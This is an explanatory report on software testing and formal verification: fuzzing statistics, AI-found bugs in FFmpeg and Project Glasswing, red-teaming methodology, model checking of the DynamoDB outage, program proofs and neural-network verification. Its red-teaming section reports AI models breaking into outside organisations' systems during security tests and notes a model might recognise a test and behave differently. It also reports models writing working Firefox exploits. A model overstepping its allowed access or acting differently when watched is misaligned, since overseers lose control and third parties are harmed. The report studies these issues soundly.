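In their example, Google's 25,000 machines find nothing new in a month. Google then runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer would find at most five more in a month. Google's larger search therefore gives substantial protection against anyone who searches the same way, but a fault that random changes would almost never hit may be easy to find by reading the code.

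Testers can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new failure using a formula developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It divides the number of distinct failures seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If a million random inputs produce 40 distinct failures, five of which occur only once, the chance is about five in a million. The estimate is rough for a guided fuzzer, whose inputs depend on earlier ones, and does not apply to any other method.

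### Old faults in FFmpeg

FFmpeg, a video-processing library used by browsers, media players and streaming services, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model had found a 16-year-old flaw in it. FFmpeg numbers the slices in each video frame and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In the table's 16-bit entries, 65,535 means "no slice", but nothing stops the slice numbers from reaching 65,535. If a real slice gets that number, the decoder cannot distinguish it from "no slice" and writes outside its reserved memory.

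Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame. Coverage guidance does little to push a fuzzer towards 65,536 of them, because the program runs the same code for each slice. AFL counts repetitions, but it groups the counts into bands, the highest of which starts at 128, so going from 200 slices in a frame to 20,000 doesn't register as progress.

The flaw would be hard to exploit, and Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical. Several hundred runs of the model on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, also found other flaws. The researchers say a sanitizer confirmed every report, so none was a false alarm.

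The company depthfirst, which sells a security agent, soon reported another 21 flaws in *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* and said finding them cost about $1,000, without access to Mythos. By its dates, 12 of the 21 had been in the code since 2012 or earlier, one of them since 2003, and four had been added in 2025. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* describes another 16-year-old flaw, which the security company JFrog found in a different decoder.

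These discoveries do not show that models are better than fuzzers in general. FFmpeg's developers had spent years repairing the faults that fuzzers found, so the remaining faults were bound to be hard for fuzzers to find. A fair comparison has to test each method on the same faults.

### Four methods and 21 known bugs

Anthropic ran such a comparison on *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reported the results on 4 December 2026. The test used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, nine in the database program SQLite and the rest in three libraries for images and data compression.

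Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each repair and tried four methods of finding the bug. In code review, it read the code and tested suspected faults. In informal correctness proofs, it reasoned about the code's correctness without a computer checking each step. It also assisted a fuzzer and directed a symbolic execution tool. The model had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions.

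In the "blind" trials, the model had to work out which rule the code should obey, while in the "informed" trials, the researchers told it which rule the bug violated.

| Method | Found blind, out of 21 | Found informed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

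In the informed trials with symbolic execution, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two.

Supplying the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21, so the main difficulty for these two methods in the blind trials was working out what the code was supposed to do. Fuzzing found only one more bug. With the rule, a fuzzer can detect a violation, but it still has to generate an input that causes one.

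The informed scores probably overstate what a written specification would achieve in practice, because a real project has many rules and nobody can tell the reviewer which one the code breaks. With 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 in the blind trials is too small to show that code review is better than informal proofs.

A model might also do well because its training data described these bugs. To check this, the researchers asked nine models about the bugs without showing them the code. The older Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it was about as likely to claim to recall bugs that the researchers had invented.

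In blind code review, the newer Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model had recognised from memory, and ten of the other 12. Memory may explain part of that difference, though the nine may have been harder to find. Memory is less likely to explain the large gap between methods in the table, because the same model used all four.

Anthropic designed and ran the comparison on its own models. The trials also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the software, as judged by a language model. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known to maintainers, and Anthropic said it was reporting the other 127.

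### Who has checked the findings

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search widely used open-source software for security flaws under Project Glasswing. Its public dashboard for 2 November 2026 lists 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17 per cent, and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent of those reviewed.

A candidate may be only a suspicion, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as any distinct crash or hypothetical vulnerability the model produced, before anyone has assessed it. The 94 per cent also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

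That rate would apply to the other 31,590 candidates only if the firms had reviewed a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* quotes a warning from the security company Echo that the sample reviewed by May was probably not random. The figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) support this. By May, outside firms had reviewed about 1,900 findings, most of them from the 1,752 assessed findings that the model had rated high or critical. The model gave only 27 per cent of all candidates such a rating. If half of the candidates still unreviewed in November are real, then 57 per cent of all candidates are real.

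Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November he counted 7,349 entries, of which 28 per cent were duplicates (1,654) or withdrawn (419). The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic and the maintainers both lack people to check the findings, so slow repairs do not mean that the findings are false. The number of repairs is also uncertain. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 repairs in the ledger but 421 on the dashboard.

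The model also tends to overrate how serious its findings are. Among the flaws whose ratings Garrity could compare, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Carlini and colleagues had earlier reported that contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 cases. Maintainers may know more than contractors about how people use the software. In one case from Help Net Security, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

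False alarms are also more common in some projects than in others. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from the project and analysed 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic had reported in the Firefox browser using an earlier model. They credit this result to sanitizers, which can distinguish real memory errors from false ones. Many other kinds of flaw have no such automatic check.

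In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a big problem" that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so it publishes a digital fingerprint of each report instead. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to verify that the text has not changed, but they cannot judge whether the report is right until Anthropic releases it.

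Exaggerated findings also occur outside AI. *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing research, examined a paper that claimed seven vulnerabilities in current web browsers. The browsers' developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

### Red-teaming as a measurement

Red teams test an AI model by trying to make it do things its developer forbids, such as giving instructions for a weapon. To interpret their results, a reader needs to know who attacked, what access they had, how much they could spend, how they judged success and when they stopped.

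Anthropic's tests of its models as attackers show how much results depend on the test conditions. Each model was given 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 attempts, and the earlier Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security points out that every attempt started from a crash somebody had already found, and that the test removed the browser's sandbox and other protections. The results therefore show how the models compare at one stage of an attack, but not how likely either is to break into an ordinary copy of Firefox.

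The reported success rate depends just as much on the number of attempts. If an attack works once in 100 tries on average, a report could give the same model's success rate as 1 per cent per try or 63 per cent within 100 tries. Angell and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B differed in this way, depending on whether the model gave one answer to each request or 10,000.

Grading and stopping rules can also change the result. A grader who counts every answer that starts to comply as a success will report more successes than one who checks whether the instructions would work. A team that stops when new failures become scarce may leave many undiscovered, for the reason Böhme and Falk found in fuzzing.

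If a red team finds nothing, the result is evidence only about similar efforts. Suppose 50 testers each spend 40 hours attacking a model and all fail. By the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 6 per cent of similar testers would succeed in 40 hours. That bound does not cover testers who have 400 hours, can alter the model's weights or learn a new method next month. It may also not hold if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

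One success can show that an attack is possible. According to Anthropic's May update, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Earlier models' failures showed only that they had not succeeded with the tools and attempts they were given.

A search can also miss failures if it does not cover the records that contain them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search them because there were so many, and the search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company identified that set in August, while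 preparing records for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, which a more careful reading of the original transcripts would not have revealed. Anthropic has since widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

A red team's success rate is also a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use. The team chooses requests it expects to cause trouble, just as testers hand-pick driving scenarios, and it does not measure how common such requests are or how often ordinary ones fail.

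The average rate across all users can be just as misleading about a determined attacker. An attacker who finds a request that works can repeat it as often as the service allows, even if other users rarely send such requests.

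## Checking every state of a design and proving code correct

Two formal methods can cover cases that no fuzzer or red team tries. *Model checking* explores every state that a description of the system allows. *Program proof* shows from the code that a statement about the program holds for every input.

### States and steps

A model checker needs a *model*, a simplified description of the system in a precise language. The model lists everything worth tracking, such as which program holds which task. A *state* is one complete set of values for those things, and a *step* is an action that turns one state into another. An *invariant* is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach.

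The checker begins with the starting state and works out every state that a single step can produce. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, testing the invariant in every state along the way. If a state breaks the invariant, the checker returns the sequence of steps that led there, called a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the invariant holds throughout the model.

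This method suits timing faults, like the one that silenced the alarms in Ohio, because a model checker tries every order of steps.

### The DynamoDB outage

Late on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many of the company's other cloud services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a latent race condition in the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate the database's name into network addresses.

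One program, the planner, regularly issues a new plan for these addresses. Three identical workers, which AWS calls enactors, run independently in separate zones. Each picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the one in force, and then applies it to one address record after another. When a worker finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own.

On the night of the outage, one worker was unusually delayed and was still applying an old plan when another worker applied a much newer one. As the faster worker began its clean-up, the slow worker, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with the old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just become the active one.

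The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in an inconsistent state, which prevented the workers from repairing the damage. Engineers found the source within an hour and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but some other services did not recover until the afternoon.

### Nine steps in 84 orders

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified version of this system within two weeks, using the model checker Spin. A later blog post, *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, reworked it in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps. Both models have a planner and two workers. In the TLA+ version, a worker handles each plan in three steps: receiving the next plan from a queue, applying it, and cleaning up. The invariant is that nothing ever deletes the active plan.

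A very small case breaks this rule. Suppose the planner has issued plans 1, 2 and 3, and a worker's clean-up deletes any plan numbered at least two below the one it has just applied.

| Step | Action | Active plan | Deleted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 receives plan 1 | none | none |
| 2 | Worker 2 receives plan 2 | none | none |
| 3 | Worker 2 applies plan 2 | 2 | none |
| 4 | Worker 2 cleans up, but plan 1 is too recent to delete | 2 | none |
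| 5 | Worker 2 receives plan 3 | 2 | none |
| 6 | Worker 2 applies plan 3 | 3 | none |
| 7 | Worker 1 at last applies plan 1 | 1 | none |
| 8 | Worker 2 cleans up and deletes plan 1 | 1 | 1 |

Worker 1 takes three steps, including a clean-up, and worker 2 takes six. Each worker's steps come in a fixed order, so an ordering of all nine depends only on which three places worker 1's steps occupy. There are 84 possible orderings, and only two break the rule. In both, worker 1 takes its plan first, waits while worker 2 completes five steps, and then applies plan 1 before worker 2's last clean-up. The two orderings differ only in whether worker 1 does its own clean-up before or after worker 2's last one.

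A tester could not count on seeing a bad ordering in two of every 84 runs, because the orderings are not equally likely in practice. If both workers normally finish quickly, one of them will hardly ever stall long enough to produce a bad ordering.

The first TLA+ version of the model could not show the fault. Its author had asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model, and the translation treated a worker's three steps as one indivisible action. With the steps combined, the three jobs can happen in only three orders, and in each the plans take effect in the order 1, 2, 3. The race appeared once the author split the action into separate steps.

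Younas's first rule required the addresses to stay valid whenever a plan newer than the active one had already been applied. After rereading AWS's report, he replaced it with the simpler rule that the active plan must never be deleted, and Spin found essentially the same counterexample.

Both authors knew what they were looking for. Younas acknowledges that he had the benefit of hindsight and had to guess at details of AWS's design. The models show that a checker easily finds this race in a small description that separates the right steps, but not that an engineer designing the system would have thought to separate them. According to Thoughtworks' *Formal verification*, AWS itself has used TLA+ on DynamoDB's replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms, but checking one part of a service does not protect against a race in another.

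### State explosion

Larger versions of the model have far more orderings. Two workers that handle three plans each can interleave their steps in 48,620 ways, and three workers can do so in about 228 billion. A model checker avoids most of the work of checking every ordering because it stores the states it has visited, and many orderings pass through the same states. A worker with nine steps can be at ten points, so three workers have only 1,000 combinations of positions, although the checker must also record which plans are active or deleted.

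Younas's run stored 23,201 states of 64 bytes each, or about 1.5 MB. A third of the steps it explored led to a state it had already stored.

The number of states multiplies as a system grows. Ten workers that can each be in any of ten positions have 10 billion (10^10) possible states, which would take up 640 GB at 64 bytes per state. Twenty workers have 10^20. Adding one 32-bit number to the model can multiply the total by up to 4.3 billion. This growth, called *state explosion*, is the main limit on model checking.

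The simplest remedy is to leave details out of the model. AWS has three workers, and its plans assign weights to sets of load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. Younas modeled two workers and represented each plan by a single number. Such an *abstraction* is safe for checking an invariant if the model still allows everything the real system can do. The model may also allow things the real system cannot do, which can cause false alarms but cannot hide a fault. Combining a worker's three steps was unsafe because it removed orderings that occur in the real system.

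A checker can also skip orderings that make no difference. Suppose ten programs each change one variable that nothing else uses. They can run in about 3.6 million orders, which together pass through 1,024 states, but every order ends in the same state. *Partial-order reduction* explores just one of these orders, which has only 11 states. The method is sound only if the steps are independent and the invariant does not depend on the states in between.

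If the workers are interchangeable, the checker can treat "worker 1 is applying plan 5 and worker 2 is idle" as the same state as "worker 2 is applying plan 5 and worker 1 is idle". This is called *symmetry reduction*, and it can cut the number of states by a factor of up to two for two workers, six for three, and about 3.6 million for ten.

*Symbolic model checking* stores a formula instead of a list of states. The formula "worker 1 is idle and the active plan is newer than plan 3" may describe millions of states, and the checker can use it to calculate a single formula for all the states reachable from them in one step. Some formulas stay short as the system grows, but others become too large to handle.

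In *bounded model checking*, a solver searches for a counterexample of at most a chosen number of steps. The counterexample in the table takes 11 steps, including the planner's three. With a limit of ten, the solver would correctly find no violation within that limit, despite the fault. Bounded checking is therefore good at finding faults, but it proves an invariant only if the engineer can show that any violation would appear within the limit.

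### Any number of workers

A proof by *induction* can cover every state of a system with unlimited workers and plans, even though no checker can list them all. It shows that the invariant holds at the start and that no step can break it.

Younas repaired his model by combining the troublesome statements into one indivisible action. In the small example, a worker takes plan *p* and checks whether it has already been deleted. If it has, the worker changes nothing. Otherwise, the worker makes plan *p* active and deletes only plans numbered *p* − 2 or lower, so the active plan still exists after the action. The planner only issues new plans, so it cannot break the rule either. This argument holds for any number of workers.

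The same argument fails when a worker takes three separate steps. A worker that has applied plan 3 can safely delete plan 1 only if plan 1 is not active, and nothing guarantees this, because another worker may have acted in between. The proof fails at the deletion step, which is where the race occurs.

The drawback of this repair is that the other workers must wait while one applies its changes without interruption. AWS said it had switched off the planner and the workers worldwide, and that it would fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

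### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

Program proof applies the same kind of reasoning to code. The following lines find the smallest of *n* distance readings, which a braking system might use to respond to the nearest obstacle:

```
smallest = gap[1]
i = 1
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    if gap[i] < smallest:
        smallest = gap[i]
```

The *precondition* is what must be true before the code runs. Here *n* must be at least 1, because otherwise there is no first reading. The *postcondition* is what must be true when the code finishes. Here `smallest` must equal one of the *n* readings, and no reading can be lower. Without the requirement that `smallest` equal one of the readings, a program that always returned minus a million would pass.

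A loop can repeat any number of times, so the proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass through it. The invariant here is that `smallest` is the lowest of the first *i* readings and *i* is no greater than *n*. It is true at the start, when *i* is 1. Each pass moves to the next reading and keeps the lower value, so the invariant stays true. The loop stops when *i* equals *n*, so `smallest` is then the lowest of all *n* readings. The loop must stop because *n* − *i* falls by one on every pass.

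If the programmer had written `while i < n - 1`, the loop would stop when *i* is 9 for ten readings, and the invariant would cover only the first nine. The postcondition would not follow, because the program would never check the last reading. A test with ten different readings in random order would still pass nine times out of ten.

These statements also let engineers prove a large program in pieces. When another procedure uses this code, they only have to prove that there is at least one reading, and can then rely on the postcondition without examining the loop again. Finding the loop invariant is often the hardest part, because it must be strong enough to imply the postcondition and must also remain true on every pass.

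### A proof that would not go through

TimSort is the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer estimated that it runs on billions of devices. They had proved two simpler Java sorting routines correct with a tool called KeY, and chose TimSort as a harder challenge. In 2015 they and three colleagues reported that they could not prove it correct because it contained a fault.

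The routine finds *runs*, stretches of data that are already in order, and merges them into longer ones. It keeps a list of the lengths of runs waiting to be merged. According to a comment in the code, each length must be greater than the next one, and greater than the next two added together. When this rule holds, the lengths grow quickly from the end of the list to the beginning, so even an enormous array needs only a short list. Java's programmers reserved 40 places for the largest arrays, which would have been enough if the rule had always held.

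After adding a run, the routine merges runs to restore the invariant, but it checks only the end of the list. Suppose the run lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and the routine adds a run of 30. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, it merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It checks that 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and that 45 is greater than 30, then stops. But 120 is now less than 80 + 45, so the invariant no longer holds.

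One run that is too short does no immediate harm. The program crashes only when there are so many short runs that the list outgrows its 40 places. The researchers worked backwards from the worst case to build an array that causes this crash. The smallest one they found had 67,108,864 elements and needed 41 places.

Large random tests would not have helped much, because the fault requires a long, carefully arranged sequence of runs of unequal length. In shuffled data, natural runs are usually only two or three elements long, and TimSort extends every short run to a minimum length, which is 16 for an array of this size. Nearly all the runs therefore start out the same length and merge in pairs.

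After an earlier bug report revealed a symptom of this fault, Java's maintainers increased the number of places for medium-sized arrays from 19 to 24 but did not change the merging code. The researchers say that writing an exact specification let them discover the broken invariant in an afternoon. Their repair makes the routine check one more run before it stops merging, with almost no effect on speed.

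Verifying the repaired version took much more work. CWI, the Dutch research institute where the study took place, says the proof needed more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones. About one step in 440 was manual. The proof shows that the procedures involved in the fault finish without crashing and preserve the invariant, but it does not show that the output is sorted. The tool ran out of memory on two long merging procedures because they had so many possible paths, though neither changes the list of run lengths.

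Python's developers adopted the repair that had been proved correct, but Java's developers kept the faulty merging code and made the list longer instead. In 2018, other researchers found that Java's correction was wrong.

Code can be correct even when an invariant stated in its comments is false. The KeY project's *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* describes a proof that another sorting routine in Java's standard library was correct, although one of the loop invariants in the routine's comments was false.

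### Twenty person-years for one kernel

For years, such proofs took so much work that they were limited to small, critical pieces of software and to hardware, where chip makers expanded formal checking after the Pentium fault. The best-known software example is the seL4 kernel, the part of an operating system that controls how other programs use the processor and memory. A team in Australia completed the main proof in 2009. It took about 200,000 lines of proof to cover about 8,700 lines of C, and roughly 20 person-years of work. Nearly half of that effort went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

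The seL4 team used a *proof assistant*, a program that lets people write a proof and checks every step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces these programs back to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. Another proof assistant, Rocq, began in 1984 under the name Coq. Proof assistants can help find a proof, but the guarantee comes from a much smaller program that checks the finished proof. The proof can come from a person, a search program or a language model, because the checker accepts it only if every step follows.

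Language models have begun to take over the work of writing proofs. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees when it is carried out. The proof, written in Rocq about a model of the system, took engineers four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI tools were not good enough to help. The engineers say they would not be surprised if an AI agent could now do more than 95 per cent of it.

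*Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes a larger project in which AI agents, overseen mainly by one person, wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for around 50 textbook data structures and algorithms in a few weeks. Textbook algorithms are a favourable test because authors have already explained what each one should do and why it works.

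### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that people already use. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Both companies are reporting their own results and have an interest in showing that the method works.

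The project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests. Each test has an *entry point*, a short function that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. A fuzzer calls this function repeatedly to see whether it crashes, but the same function can also serve as the basis of a theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover all inputs under 64 MB. For each input, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

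Proving that a program makes no memory errors requires showing that every read and write stays within the memory reserved for it. In CGIF, this includes showing that the compressor never writes more codes than it has room for. No such proof exists for the faulty version, because the extra clear codes can exceed the space. An attempt to prove it would therefore fail near the fault, without anyone first having to guess which image causes the overflow.

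Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs, and a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report that relies on another outlet's account. Nobody could review that much text by hand. Rocq checked that the proofs matched the specifications, so the result does not depend on whether Claude's reasoning was reliable.

Rocq checks these proofs, unlike the informal ones in the comparison on 21 known bugs, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). An informal proof can lead to a real fault, which a test then confirms, but its conclusion that code is correct may be mistaken.

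Anthropic says the work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. РБК-Украина puts the number in the hundreds and describes several of them. One fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find it because they tend to use small inputs, which let them run more tests per second. A decompression program could write outside its memory if a counter fell below zero. A third program read outside its memory only if operations on open files happened in a certain order. РБК-Украина also reports that Claude repaired the faults it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

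A proof can miss faults that lie outside the limits of its theorem. For example, a proof of the image decoder restricted to inputs under 32 MB could have succeeded with that fault still present.

Anthropic acknowledges that the proofs do not make the libraries free of bugs. РБК-Украина reports that each guarantee applies only to the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The proofs cover single-threaded programs, so they do not address races between parts of a program that run at the same time. They also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they run different machine code compiled from the same source.

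The theorem is much narrower than seL4's. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel's code behaves as a detailed specification describes, whereas a no-crash proof would also hold for an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down, so comparing the two projects does not directly show how language models changed the effort of proof. The Anthropic study does show how much work a project can save by reusing specifications that programmers have already written in another form.

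### Writing and maintaining specifications

Many serious faults do not cause crashes. Help Net Security describes one that Anthropic found in Caliptra, a security component built into chips. The flaw was in the component's software update process and could have allowed unverified software to run. A proof that the update process never crashes would not have found it. Someone would have had to write a rule for the prover stating that only verified software may run.

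*Cyber Defence*, Metz's New York Times report on start-ups that use AI to verify software, presents specifying correct behaviour as the main difficulty. Someone must define how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it, and software is much messier than mathematics, which has had settled rules for centuries. Designers also cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using the application. Anthropic's comparison on known bugs is consistent with this, since informal proofs did far better when the researchers supplied the rule.

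Proofs also need maintenance. Quentin Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells tools for proving programs. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for copying memory securely that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof because its search methods had changed. He knew how to repair the proof, but expected to need several days and kept putting it off until he gave the task to an AI agent. If the code changes, engineers have to prove the affected parts again. For instance, small changes to TimSort's central invariant forced the researchers to redo the proofs of whole procedures almost from scratch.

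## Proving properties of neural networks

A trained network's arithmetic is simple enough for a prover to reason about directly, even though the network has no procedures or loop invariants. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verifier's task as showing that no input in a chosen region leads to an output in a set marked unsafe. For the pedestrian detector, the region might contain every image in which each pixel is within two brightness levels, out of 255, of the same pixel in one photograph. An output would be unsafe if "pedestrian" did not have the highest score.

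### Bounding a network with two units

Most networks that verifiers handle use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. For example, a network with two such units could compute *y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) for inputs from −1 to 1, and an engineer might want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, works out the lowest and highest value that each step could produce. Both relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method allows both units to output 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once.

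The verifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the range at *x* = 0. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero, so *y* is between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero, and *y* is again between 0 and 1. The claim therefore holds for the whole range. *Branch and bound* repeats this process. It bounds the output, splits any part where the bounds are too loose, and continues until it has proved the claim for every part or found an input that violates it. A split can divide an input's range or separate the cases where a unit is on and off.

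Tighter bounds reduce splitting. *Linear relaxation* encloses the graph of each unit between straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) is never above (*x* + 1)/2, and relu(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these two limits, *x* cancels and leaves 1, which proves the claim without any split. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve the dependence of both units on the same *x*. *Zonotopes* also preserve this dependence by writing each value as a centre plus shared terms that vary between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on this method.

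*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, calls a method *incomplete* if it stops after computing bounds. Such a method never misses a violation, but it may fail to prove a true claim. A *complete* method, such as branch and bound on a ReLU network, reaches a definite answer given enough time.

### A spike one millionth wide

Suppose training has left a fault in this network, a triangular spike that is 10^-6 wide and 100 high, centred on *x* = 0.5. Three more units can produce it by adding this term to *y*:

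2 × 10^8 × [relu(*x* − *a*) − 2 relu(*x* − 0.5) + relu(*x* − *b*)],

where *a* and *b* are the left and right edges of the spike.

The claim that *y* is at most 1.5 is now false, but only on about one two-millionth of the range. The probability that a million uniform random tests all miss the spike is (1 − 5 × 10^-7)^1,000,000, or about 61 per cent. A search that follows the slope uphill is unlikely to do better, because the slope leads towards *x* = 1 from any positive *x* outside the spike, and a search with steps much wider than the spike will almost always pass over it.

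Using the network's weights, the verifier first calculates upper limits on *y*. Interval bounds give about 200 million and linear relaxation gives about 150 million. Neither is low enough to prove the claim, so the verifier has to split the range of *x*. The five units switch on or off at *x* = 0, *a*, 0.5 and *b*, which divides the range into five pieces. On each piece *y* is a straight line, so its highest value is at one of the ends. Checking the ends gives *y* = 100.5 at *x* = 0.5, which is a counterexample. With enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier is guaranteed to find the spike, but rounding errors can cause real verifiers to fail.

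With a single input, a tester could run more trials, and six million would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the spike. This becomes impractical with more inputs. If a network has five inputs and fails only when each falls within a particular thousandth of its range, the faulty region fills 10^-15 of the input space. A tester would need about 3 × 10^15 random trials for the same chance of hitting it, which would take 95 years at a million a second. A weight of 200 million would look suspicious in a real network, but eight successive layers that each multiply by 11 produce about the same slope.

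### Why the work grows so fast

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with *n* units has up to 2^*n* on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Verifiers avoid checking most of them because bounds often show that a unit stays on or stays off throughout the region. Only the undecided units need to be split into two cases, but 30 of them can still produce about a billion combinations, and 40 about a trillion. A larger region usually leaves more units undecided. Loose bounds also get looser from layer to layer. If each layer unnecessarily doubles their width, they are 1,024 times too wide after ten layers.

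Splitting the input ranges and checking each piece separately works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2^3,072.

Better engineering is unlikely to remove this difficulty altogether. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Solving logic puzzles also belongs to this class. Anyone can build a ReLU network that gives a certain output only if its inputs solve a given puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

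### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Reluplex was the first verifier to handle networks of several hundred units, up from the 10 to 20 hidden units that earlier tools had managed. Katz and colleagues tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Engineers therefore trained 45 networks, with 300 ReLU units each, to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

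Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks that produce an output at every point between the tested ones.

Reluplex starts with values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may break the ReLU rule at some units, and then repairs those units one by one. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into the two cases. After it had split on about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds often settled all the others. These are some of the results:

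| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
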